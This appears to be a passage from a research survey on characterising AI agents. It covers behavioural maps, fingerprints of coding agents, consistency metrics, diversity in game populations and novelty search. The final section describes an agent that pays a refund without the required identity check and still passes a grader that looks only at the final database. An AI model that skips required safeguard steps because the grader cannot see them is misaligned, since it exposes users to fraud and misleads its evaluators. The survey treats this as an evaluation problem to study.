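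Similar behaviour among related models doesn't fully explain the ALFWorld result. When map neighbours had to come from a different model family, the effect on edit distance was still 0.60. It was 0.61 after a regression removed the part explained by success rates and model size, and 0.31 when both checks were applied together. In the other environments, little of the effect remained after the regression.

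A model's position on the map could also help predict its success rate. For ALFWorld, predictions based on this position and the other 99 models' success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. For MiniWoB++, the correlation was only 0.28, compared with 0.64 for model size. How natural certain household actions are for a model is apparently a poor predictor of whether it can operate a web page.

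Changing the harness also moves an agent on the map. Using recordings from τ-bench, Fujikawa and colleagues measured how adding a component, such as a planning step or a search through older history, moved each of 12 models. The sum of the movements for two components predicted the movement with both present well. The median cosine similarity between predicted and actual movements was 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This worked less well in ALFWorld, where the median was 0.63.

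### Fingerprints of coding agents

A *behavioural fingerprint* is a pattern of actions that identifies an agent. Finding one requires only recordings of the agent's actions, without the action probabilities that a map needs. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, analysed existing runs of ten coding agents that tried to fix problems in real software. She reduced each run to a sequence of actions, such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test, and merged sequences that often occur together into longer units. A classifier then identified the agent behind an unseen run with 85.7% accuracy. The paper gives the accuracy of guessing as 11.1%, which corresponds to nine agents rather than ten. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed when the unseen runs came from tasks that it hadn't seen either.

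These agents solved between 12% and 59% of their tasks, so most pairs had different results. Two agents solved nearly the same share, but their runs looked very different.

| | Claude 3.7 in the SWE-agent harness | DeepSeek-R1 in the DARS harness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.7% | 47.0% |
| Average steps per run | 33.6 | 24.0 |
| Searched or read files at least twice before the first edit | 97% | 33% |
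| Ran a test within five steps of an edit | 18% | 86% |

The last row may exaggerate the difference. The newer Claude models did much of their work through general shell commands, and tests run that way may not have been labeled "test".

The harness also affects which actions an agent takes, so a fingerprint describes the model and harness together. Oderinwale compared action distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance defined earlier. The divergence was 0.53 for the same model in two harnesses and 0.52 for different generations of a model family, but only 0.25 for Claude 3.7 and a smaller model trained to imitate its runs.

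Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, took this into account by collecting separate reference fingerprints for each harness. They wanted to check whether a service really uses the model it advertises, and designed three small coding tasks to bring out differences:

- In one, the agent fixes a simple bug and may or may not check its work.
- In another, the first test run can fail with a temporary error.
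- In the third, an existing test can contradict the user's instructions.

Each task has an ordinary version and a changed one, so a fingerprint consists of six runs, which are summarised by 272 numbers. With 15 reference fingerprints per model, the method identified the right model out of 24 in 91.4%, 96.3% and 98.9% of cases in the three harnesses, compared with 4% for guessing.

Identification was harder when the service might be using a model with no reference fingerprint. The method then correctly identified 71% to 76% of runs by known models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of runs by unknown ones. Wang and colleagues didn't match the models by success, and their 272 numbers include facts about the final code and the wording of the agent's messages. Models are therefore recognisable from complete runs, but the results don't show how much the actions alone contribute.

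Oderinwale found that one recognisable habit, making at least five edits in a row, was associated with failure. For DeepSeek-V3 in the Moatless harness, 43% of runs contained such a streak. Of those runs, 80% failed, compared with 59% of runs without one. For Claude 3.5, the pass rate was 11% with a streak and 26% without.

An edit streak is a useful warning but a weak basis for stopping a run. One in five of the DeepSeek runs with a streak still succeeded, and predicting failure for every run, with or without a streak, would have been right about 68% of the time. Difficult tasks may cause both the streaks and the failures, in which case forbidding long streaks wouldn't help.

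### Behavioural profiles

Fingerprints can identify an agent without describing it in terms a person would use. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a vocabulary of 10 main actions, such as planning, executing and reflecting, divided into 120 detailed categories. A language model labels passages in an agent's written reasoning and its actions, and the shares of the 10 main labels form the agent's *behavioural profile*.

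One study profiled three agents by the share of labels each activity received, using 100 existing runs per agent. Two of the agents, HyperAgent and SWE-Agent, repair software. Executing made up 17.3% of HyperAgent's labels and 29.5% of SWE-Agent's, while reasoning made up 24.0% and 15.7%, respectively. The difference in executing alone puts the total variation distance between their profiles at 0.12 or more. The third agent, AG2, solved school mathematics problems and had a larger share of evaluating than the other two. Because the agents worked on different tasks, some of these differences come from the tasks. The profile also depends on how much reasoning an agent writes down.

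Gao and colleagues checked the profiles on different samples of runs and with different labelling models. They consider comparisons of the ten main actions sound for the runs they sampled, but want more validation before anyone uses the detailed labels for diagnosis. Their example supports this caution. In one failed run, SWE-Agent wrote that it should test its changes, noted that it couldn't, and submitted them anyway. In a larger sample, this pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

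The evidence was stronger for a broader pattern. In the last three turns, reflecting made up 9.5% of labels in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, a difference of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.2).

### Moving agents to new environments

Sometimes even a complete record of the steps isn't enough to tell two agents apart. Suppose one agent has learned to head for red objects and another for crosses. In a maze where the only object is a red cross, they can take the same route and get the same return. In a maze with a red ring and a blue cross, they will go to different places.

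Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to test 108 agents. They trained 12 agents by reinforcement learning, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. The other 96 were copies of these agents, each trained further on a second object. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that was new to the agents, with one new colour and two new shapes in total. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

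This measurement is an outcome signal. It separates agents because those with different preferences get different results in the new mazes, even if they got the same result in the training mazes. It requires 27,600 test episodes per agent.

The agents could have behaved erratically in these mazes, since their training never required a choice between two objects. Brown and Young tested for consistent preferences by giving each object a score and modelling the probability of choosing A over B as

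P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores imply that it chooses A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted with 89.7% accuracy which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs.

The preferences depended on the agent's whole training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature.

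Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. Suppose the level is 4 and all features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring. If the agent trains on the red ring first, ring ends up at 2 and cross at 1. Given a blue cross and a blue ring, each agent would prefer the shape it trained on first, although both have trained on the same two goals.

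In the full model, features can be learned at different speeds and can affect one another. The same 57 parameters are used for all 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order effects like the one above account for only a small part of the differences between agents. Each training history was run only once, so some of the differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

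## How much one agent varies from run to run

If the policy or the environment is random, one run of a task may go differently from the next, so describing an agent takes several runs. An average over many tasks can hide this variation, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent, built on the language model GLM-5.1, five times on the same 32 test cases. The overall quality score varied little between runs (mean 67.3 out of 100, standard deviation 0.9). But the agent passed only 15 of the cases in all five runs, failed one in all five, and passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others.

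An agent's results and its procedure can each stay the same or vary:

| | Same procedure | Varying procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | An agent on the small grid always goes north first and scores 6 | An agent on the small grid flips a coin to choose between north first and east first, and scores 6 either way |
| Varying result | A gambler makes the same bet on every spin of a roulette wheel | A customer service agent looks up the order in some runs and guesses it in others, and sometimes refunds the wrong one |

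*ARIA* (2026) tests car infotainment systems with an existing language model. In one scenario, all five runs correctly reported a bug, but the number of calls to the model varied from run to run, with a mean of 66.6 and a standard deviation of 18.0.

Results and procedure don't always vary independently, though. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents repeatedly on tasks such as ordering a test. When a Llama model chose its words with almost no randomness, its actions varied in all 10 groups of runs that included a success, but in only 1 of the 11 groups that never succeeded. No group passed every run while changing what it ordered. For some tasks the grader checks only the order, so changing the order changes the result.

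### Measuring consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, defines separate measures for results and procedure. The evaluator runs each task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed. *Outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)².

A task that the agent solves in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and so does a task it solves in only one. Two or three successes score 0.04, and none or five score 1. The measure therefore treats reliable failure like reliable success, unlike pass^k, which counts only repeated success. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the rest scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task scores about 0.04 over many runs per task.

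The score is too high on average by 4p(1 − p)/K, where K is the number of runs and p is the true success rate, so the error is larger with fewer runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its average score over five runs is 0.2 because, by luck, some tasks have the same result in four or all five runs. Scores are comparable only when they use the same number of runs.

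This measure is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of it. Its average can't be lower than the value the formula gives for the agent's overall success rate. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs must therefore score at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed.

Some published scores also predate the current formula. The team's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that an error in the preprint gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three.

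For procedure, the evaluator compares every pair of runs of the same task in two ways:

- Consistency of action frequencies is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the shares of each type of action.
- Consistency of action order is 1 minus the average edit distance, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

Suppose the earlier five-step customer service agent asks for confirmation before issuing the return in four runs and after issuing it in the fifth. Six of the ten pairs of runs match exactly and four have a distance of 0.40, so the average distance is 0.16. The agent scores 0.84 for order and 1 for frequencies. If the final database is correct every time, its outcome consistency is also 1.

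The two scores for procedure have different scales. If two runs take the same steps in the same order, except that one repeats a lookup, the pair scores about 0.98 for frequencies but 0.83 for order.

Like other comparisons of recorded actions, these scores depend on what counts as the same action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tool names from the values the agent passes to the tools, and hypothesizes that the names repeat more reliably.

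Like Playstyle Distance, *GraphACM* (2026) compares only actions taken in the same situation, but it does so across repeated runs of one agent. It merges equivalent situations from several runs into shared points on a graph and measures how often the agent makes the same choice at each point. This also shows where the runs diverge, which a single score for the task cannot show.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

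Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, where an assistant has to browse the web, read files and run code, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults.

Where possible, they set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to 0. The model then always picks the most likely next word, but its runs can still differ. Rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests, and even a tiny one can change which word is most likely. Web pages and simulated customers can also vary between runs. According to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), small differences in a tool's reply can lead an agent to take different actions even when its own choices are deterministic. The scores therefore describe an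 agent in its environment, not the model alone.

On the Princeton University tracker, outcome consistency scores combined across the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87, with a median of 0.70. With five runs per task, a score of 0.70 means that between 31% and 47% of tasks had both successes and failures, depending on how evenly the runs split. Newer models were considerably more accurate but only slightly more consistent.

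All 15 agents scored higher for action frequencies (0.77 to 0.90) than for action order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and suggest that agents need more stable planning. They may be right, but the two scores use different scales, which would produce some of the gap even if agents only occasionally added or dropped a step.

The tracker's pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* give these scores on the 26 airline tasks:

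| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Action frequencies | Action order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but their outcome consistency was similar because Haiku failed most tasks every time. With only 26 tasks, each outcome consistency score probably has a standard error of around 0.07, so the differences between these scores could be due to chance.

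Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. In some cases, repeated failure is a simpler explanation for consistent outcomes. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded 16.7% of the time and had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, but the lowest consistency scores of all for action frequencies and action order. It usually failed, but its actions varied from run to run. Some models also became more consistent on GAIA as the tasks got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

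### Reproducible returns and reproducible behaviour

Research on robot control has separated variation in returns from variation in behaviour. In 2023, Flageat and colleagues defined a policy's reproducibility as how little its returns vary over repeated episodes, then extended the idea to behaviour. In their example, a robot that fetches breakfast ingredients might succeed every morning but take a different route each time. People in the kitchen couldn't learn to keep out of its way, so the variation could be dangerous even though the return stayed the same.

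They trained policies on two simulated robots, with noise in the sensors, motors or other parts of the system, and ran each policy 256 times. On the four-legged Ant with noisy motors, the reinforcement-learning method SAC had an average return of 6,752, with a median absolute deviation of 119. An evolutionary method, which tries random changes to the policy and moves it in the direction that raises the return, averaged only 4,349, but its deviation was 0.9. These deviations don't reflect rare bad episodes, as in the example of the burned eggs. Results that use the standard deviation instead imply a spread of roughly 1,600 for SAC and 180 for the evolutionary method.

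Flageat and colleagues measured behaviour by how long each foot touched the ground during an episode. On the Ant, the methods ranked much as they had for returns, but on the other robot the evolutionary method was less reproducible. When the researchers instead used the full list of states in an episode, the evolutionary methods also looked less reproducible than their returns suggested. Consistent returns therefore did not reliably indicate consistent behaviour.

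Their formula for behaviour has a flaw, however. It takes the distances D between all pairs of episodes and computes

median(|D − median(D)|).

This measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are. If a robot takes three different routes in three episodes, all equally far from each other, the result is 0. A robot that repeats one route exactly also gets 0. The median distance would distinguish the two robots.

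### The same task and different tasks

An agent might behave similarly each time it runs one task but work quite differently on another. Banerjee and Raichura (2026) compared these two kinds of consistency in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, using 9,191 existing recordings of six coding agents.

They summarised each run by 12 features, such as its length, its share of errors and how often the agent edited files. They then trained a classifier to predict success from these features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction. Two runs count as similar if the same features push their predictions in the same direction. For example, a run with contributions of 0.3 from length and −0.1 from errors has a similarity of 1 (perfectly similar) to a run with 0.6 and −0.2, and −1 (exactly opposite) to a run with −0.3 and 0.1. An agent's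 consistency is the average similarity over all pairs of its runs. For consistency within a task, they averaged over pairs from the same task and then over tasks with at least three runs.

| Agent | Success rate | Across all runs | Within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
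| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The sixth agent, GPT-4o, solved 25% of its tasks, about as many as Llama 405B, but scored 0.81 across all runs. Only four of its tasks had enough runs for the other measure.

The Llama agents were moderately consistent when they repeated a task but had almost no common pattern across tasks. Some drop in consistency is expected because different bugs require different work. Surprisingly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency hardly dropped, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repeated attempts at the same task were less alike than its runs in general. Banerjee and Raichura warn that the tasks with repeated runs may not be typical, which could explain the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result.

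The size of the gap between the Claude and Llama agents depends on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the two groups were no longer separate. The classifier was weak, with an AUC of 0.69. Its contributions are relative to an average prediction, so they may switch sign after small changes in behaviour if an agent is close to the average. All the Llama agents used the same harness, which could account for part of the gap. The study is good evidence that the two kinds of consistency can differ, but weaker evidence that the Llama agents lacked a stable strategy.

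### Whether a fixed procedure is desirable

Consistent results are valuable when the agent is competent. If an airline's agent approves a refund in three runs out of five, customers in identical circumstances get different answers. Consistent failures are useful too, because a developer can find the tasks an agent always fails and send them to a person.

A consistent procedure is useful in fewer cases. It makes an agent easier to audit because a reviewer who knows the usual steps can spot a departure from them. If a coding agent edits files in a different order each time, its changes are harder to review and undo, even when the final code works. But a brainstorming tool that always explores the same ideas is not much use, and an agent with several ways to solve a problem may cope better with an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let evaluators leave trajectory consistency out of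 the overall score.

Fixing the procedure doesn't always make the results more reliable either. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. One strong agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. To see whether less randomness would help, they removed the randomness from word choice in three smaller existing models. In another condition, they also gave each model a plan it had written in advance and had to reuse in every run. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

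| Model | Ordinary settings | Deterministic word choice | Deterministic, with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Determinism helped two models, including UI-TARS, and hurt the third, Qwen. Adding the plan undid most of the harm to Qwen but also most of the benefit to UI-TARS.

Clearer instructions helped more consistently. In a separate test with stronger models, rewriting the tasks to state exactly what counted as success raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. The researchers used the grading scripts to write these instructions, so ordinary users might not match the gains. Some of the original variation came from agents interpreting vague requests in different but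 reasonable ways.

The researchers then drew up plans from earlier runs whose results they knew, and revised them after further runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's share rose from 58% to 65% and Kimi's from 38% to 42%, but Claude's fell from 67% to 66%. They suspect that Claude's preference for solving tasks with code caused changes that didn't show on the screen, so the feedback behind its plans was incomplete.

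## Variety of behaviour and variety of results in populations of players

The players in a population can differ from each other, just as one agent's runs can. Developers who train agents for competitive games often keep a population, because even a player that is strong on average may have an opponent that beats it. The players can differ in how they act or in which opponents they beat, and either kind of variety can exist without the other.

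### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose player A wins 80% of its games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 60% against A. Averaged over the two opponents, A's win rate is 60%, and B and C each have 45%. Ranking the players by average win rate puts A first, even though A loses most of its games against C.

A rating system such as Elo, which is used in chess, can't fix this because it gives each player one number and predicts that the higher-rated player will win more often. Here A's rating would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's, which is impossible. Games that allow such cycles are called *non-transitive*.

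*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the whole table of results between pairs of players. Each entry φ(i, j) is player i's average payoff against player j, and φ(j, i) = −φ(i, j). If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a win rate of 80% gives an average payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
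|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.07 |

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part, in which each result is the difference between two players' ratings, and a cyclic part, in which every player's gains and losses cancel. In this table the row averages serve as the ratings, so A should beat both B and C by 0.2, and B and C should draw. Subtracting these predictions from the table leaves only a cycle that average win rates don't show: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4.

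A player's average result also depends on who else is in the pool. In a pool of three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. If a second scissors player joins, the rock player wins two of its three games and the paper player wins only one, although neither has changed how it plays.

### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues use the table to measure how varied a population is. They start from its *Nash equilibrium*, which here is a mix of players that no player in the population can beat on average. For rock, paper and scissors, it consists of one third of each. If pᵢ is player i's share of the mix, the population's *effective diversity* is

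d = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0).

With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, three of the nine entries in the table for rock, paper and scissors are positive. Each has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3, so d = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. For players A, B and C, the equilibrium shares are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and d is 0.1. C makes up half the mix despite its low average because it is the only player that beats A.

(*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned earlier, uses a different measure, which compares what the policies do.)

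Adding a second scissors player leaves the value at 1/3, because the two copies split the share that one had. Adding a player with a different style but exactly the same results as an existing player also leaves the value unchanged.

A dominant player reduces effective diversity to zero. If a champion that beats rock, paper and scissors joins the population, the equilibrium consists of the champion alone. The champion can only draw with itself, so no positive entry in the payoff matrix has any weight. The other three still beat each other in a cycle, but the measure leaves them out. Balduzzi and colleagues intended this, because they aren't interested in "agents that lose in new and surprising ways".

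It also makes the measure very sensitive to small differences in win rate. A newcomer that wins 49% of its games against each of rock, paper and scissors gets no share of the equilibrium, and d stays at 1/3. If it wins 51%, it becomes the whole equilibrium and d is 0. With 1,000 games per pair, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily determine which value an evaluator reports.

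The result also depends on which players the developers have found so far. In a population of only rock and paper, paper is dominant and d is 0. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

Effective diversity has worked well as a training goal. Balduzzi and colleagues trained each player in the equilibrium only against the players it already beat or drew with. They tested this on two games in which players divide limited resources, such as ten coins over three areas. With the same training budget, the resulting populations did better than those from three other methods, including ordinary self-play. Training players to fix their weaknesses makes them more alike, as when rock practises against paper and becomes more like scissors.

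### Behavioural and response diversity

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, argue that a measure of variety should cover both how players act and what results they get. They define two quantities for a new player that might join a population.

*Behavioural diversity* is a divergence between two occupancy measures, which record how often each state-action pair occurs. One comes from games between the new player and the current mix of opponents, and the other from games between the population's current mix of players and the same opponents. The divergence can be any member of a family that includes KL divergence and total variation distance.

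*Response diversity* compares results. Each player has a result profile a, which lists its average payoff against every opponent. Mixing the existing players in different proportions produces a range of profiles, and response diversity is the squared distance from the new player's profile a′ to the nearest of these:

min over β of ‖Σₖ βₖaₖ − a′‖²,

where the proportions βₖ are non-negative and add up to 1.

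Suppose the population has one player, which always beats opponent X and always loses to opponent Y, so its profile is (1, −1). It makes 40 moves per game. The table shows three possible newcomers, with differences in behaviour measured by total variation distance and all moves weighted equally.

| Newcomer | Behavioural diversity | Result profile | Response diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the first 10 moves differently, then reaches the same positions | 0.25 | (1, −1) | 0 |
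| Plays only the last move differently, and now also beats Y | 0.025 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Plays only the last move differently, and now also loses to X | 0.025 | (−1, −1) | 4 |

The newcomer with different openings behaves differently but adds no variety to the results. The one that now beats Y behaves almost identically, except for one changed move that lets it win. Each measure misses one of these differences, which is the main reason to use both.

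The last row shows a weakness of response diversity. A player that loses to everyone is as far from the existing profile as one that beats everyone. Effective diversity avoids this problem because a player that loses to everyone else gets no share of the equilibrium. To guard against this problem during training, Liu and colleagues first improve a new player's rewards and behavioural diversity, and only then its response diversity.

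Averages can also hide variety in the results. If the population gains a player with the profile (−1, 1), an equal mix of the two players has the profile (0, 0). A new player that draws every game has the same profile, so its response diversity is 0, even though neither existing player ever draws.

### What combining the measures achieved

Liu and colleagues build a population in rounds, each time adding a player trained to do well against the current mix of opponents. They also include measures of variety in behaviour and variety in results in the training reward, each with its own weight.

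They evaluated the populations with two measures. *Exploitability* is how much the players could gain in total by switching to their best replies. It depends on the mix the method chose, which may be a poor use of the population. For example, a population with rock, paper and scissors that has faced only rock will play paper every time, which loses to scissors. *Population effectivity* is the payoff that the best possible mix of the population's players can guarantee against any opponent. It is 0 in this example because an equal mix can't lose on average.

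The next table gives results for a game in which each player picks a point on a plane with nine peaks. The payoffs combine a cycle among the peaks with a reward for being close to them. All values are multiplied by 100, and population effectivity is estimated against the strongest opponents tested.

| Added to the reward | Exploitability (lower is better) | Population effectivity (higher is better) |
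|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 13.2 ± 0.3 | −12.51 ± 0.05 |
| Behavioural diversity | 41.1 ± 1.1 | −12.58 ± 0.02 |
| Response diversity | 13.8 ± 0.4 | −12.42 ± 0.03 |
| Both | 13.3 ± 0.2 | −12.18 ± 0.04 |

Combining the measures gave the best population effectivity at this opponent strength and at three of the four weaker ones, but the advantage was small and, at the weaker strengths, mostly within the margin of error. Combining them didn't reduce exploitability. Using behavioural diversity alone tripled exploitability and hardly changed population effectivity, which suggests that the population still contained useful players but the method mixed them badly.

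The results were stronger in a simulated football game with 11 players on each side. The policy trained with both measures won 57% of its games against the one trained with response diversity alone, 69% against behavioural diversity alone and 78% against neither. It also won 74% against self-play and 80% against Balduzzi and colleagues' method. (The main text puts the average at 60%, but these five figures average 72%.)

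This is reasonable evidence that the measures complement each other in a complex game, although the benefit depends on careful tuning. The policy trained with response diversity alone beat the one trained with neither measure 61% of the time at the chosen weight, but only 49% at twice that weight and 48% at two fifths of it. The policy trained with both measures beats all the others, so the effective diversity of this group of six is zero.

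### Novelty search

Novelty search, which rewards agents for behaving differently from earlier ones, doesn't consider results at all. In its evolutionary form, it keeps the policies with the highest novelty scores. The score of a policy x is

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. Suppose earlier robots stopped 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 3 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. One that stops at 1.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5.

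Lehman and Stanley found in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that novelty search significantly outperformed a search for high scores in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. In the mazes, a search that rewards being near the goal can get stuck in a nearby dead end, while novelty search moves on once many robots have ended there.

The search depends on how the designer describes behaviour. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments used the robot's final position. This is close to an outcome signal, since it determines whether the robot reached the goal, but it also distinguishes between different kinds of failure. In the earlier trial with policy supervectors, final position did at least as well as the more detailed descriptions.

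### When extra detail hinders the search

A fuller description of behaviour can make the results of novelty search less varied. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a fuller description on three mazes and three robot control tasks. In the mazes, one description used the robot's final position and velocity, and the other used its full final state, which also includes its distance from the nearest wall in 32 directions. With the full state, novelty search reached fewer of the possible final positions, and in one maze it seemed to level off at a lower total. The wall distances probably diverted the search from new positions, because a small step past a corner can change many of the distances at once.

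The comparison somewhat favours the shorter description, because coverage counts final positions, which make up half of that description. A search using the full state may have found other kinds of variety that coverage doesn't count.

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, judged descriptions by how well the best robots performed on two tasks. In the first, seven robots had to gather in a group. In the second, five robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one at a time. Gomes and colleagues ran each search 30 times.

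| Task | Description | Numbers in the description | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Average distance from the group's centre, every 5 seconds | 50 | High |
| Gathering | Number of clusters, every 5 seconds | 50 | High |
| Gathering | Both | 100 | Slightly higher than with either alone |
| Charging | Number of survivors and average energy | 2 | Four or five robots survive |
| Charging | The same, plus average speed and distance from the station | 4 | Significantly lower |

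Lengthening the description from two numbers to four did harm, but lengthening it from 50 to 100 did not, so its length matters less than what it describes. In the gathering task, the two measurements are closely related, because robots can't be spread over many clusters and all be near the centre. In the charging task, a swarm can easily vary its speed and distance from the station while every robot runs out of energy. Most of the search went into such variations, and in almost all the behaviours explored, at most one robot survived. The search might have caught up with more time, since its scores were still rising when the runs ended.

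The successful description of the charging task is nearly an outcome signal, because it contains the same two kinds of quantity as the task's score, which weighted survivors at 90% and average energy at 10%. Searching for variety in these results worked much better than maximizing the score, which produced no viable swarm in 10 of the 30 runs. Many of those searches settled on robots that saved energy by hardly moving and so never found the station.

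But because the shorter description didn't include speed, it less often produced one elegant solution, in which robots wait almost motionless near the station until they need to recharge. Gomes and colleagues largely avoided having to choose between variety and performance by adding the task score to the selection rule. With the longer description, this produced significantly better swarms than novelty alone and still covered the same broad range of behaviours.

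### Which differences to keep

*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) explains when extra detail in the description of behaviour helps. The explanation depends on a policy's potential, which is how likely its descendants are to reach each possible score after further random changes. Describing two policies as different wastes effort on exploring both if they have the same potential, but describing them as the same when their potentials differ may cause the search to discard the more promising one. Experiments on mazes and an artificial problem largely supported this account.

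It would also explain why Lehman and Stanley found no significant harm from a longer description in one maze, which seems to contradict the result from the charging task. But a designer can't calculate potential in a real problem, because that would require already knowing the scores of all possible descendants.

Descriptions can also draw on the whole trajectory. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) note that using only the last observation assumes that it reflects what the agent did throughout the episode. Their method avoids this assumption by applying a learned encoder to several observations from the episode, and it performed about as well as existing methods in three environments. In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016), learned descriptions outperformed hand-written ones in simulated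 mazes.

Le Tolguenec and colleagues had less success with AURORA, an earlier method that also learns a description from trajectories. It found no reward in any of their six tasks. The learned description may not be the cause, because one of their novelty methods with a hand-chosen description also found no reward.

Their own method uses the whole trajectory without describing it. A neural network learns to predict what each action will lead to, and policies earn a bonus for every step that it predicts badly. This method found rewards in all six tasks, compared with five for the closest version of novelty search, and its routes through the mazes kept getting shorter. However, it explores unfamiliar events rather than every possible result. In a maze with repetitive corridors, few robots stopped in the middle because the network could already predict the events there. In a box-stacking task,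 a policy could earn a bonus for throwing boxes, but a designer who wants the gripper to reach as many positions as possible would do better to reward differences in gripper position directly.

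## Successes reached by improper steps

A customer asks for an $80 refund. One agent checks her identity before paying it, while another pays it without checking. The final databases are identical, so a grader that compares only databases passes both agents.

The argument against relying on such a pass has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Users care about some steps in themselves, whether or not those steps change the result.
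2. A grader that looks only at the final state can't detect whether the agent took those steps.
3. Therefore, a pass doesn't show that the agent acted acceptably.

Some steps matter because they prevent harm in other episodes. The identity check does little for this customer, who is genuine, but it protects everyone else's account. In a benchmark where every customer is genuine, skipping the check never leads to a bad refund. If one real caller in 200 is an impostor, an agent that skips it will send about five of every 1,000 refunds to impostors.

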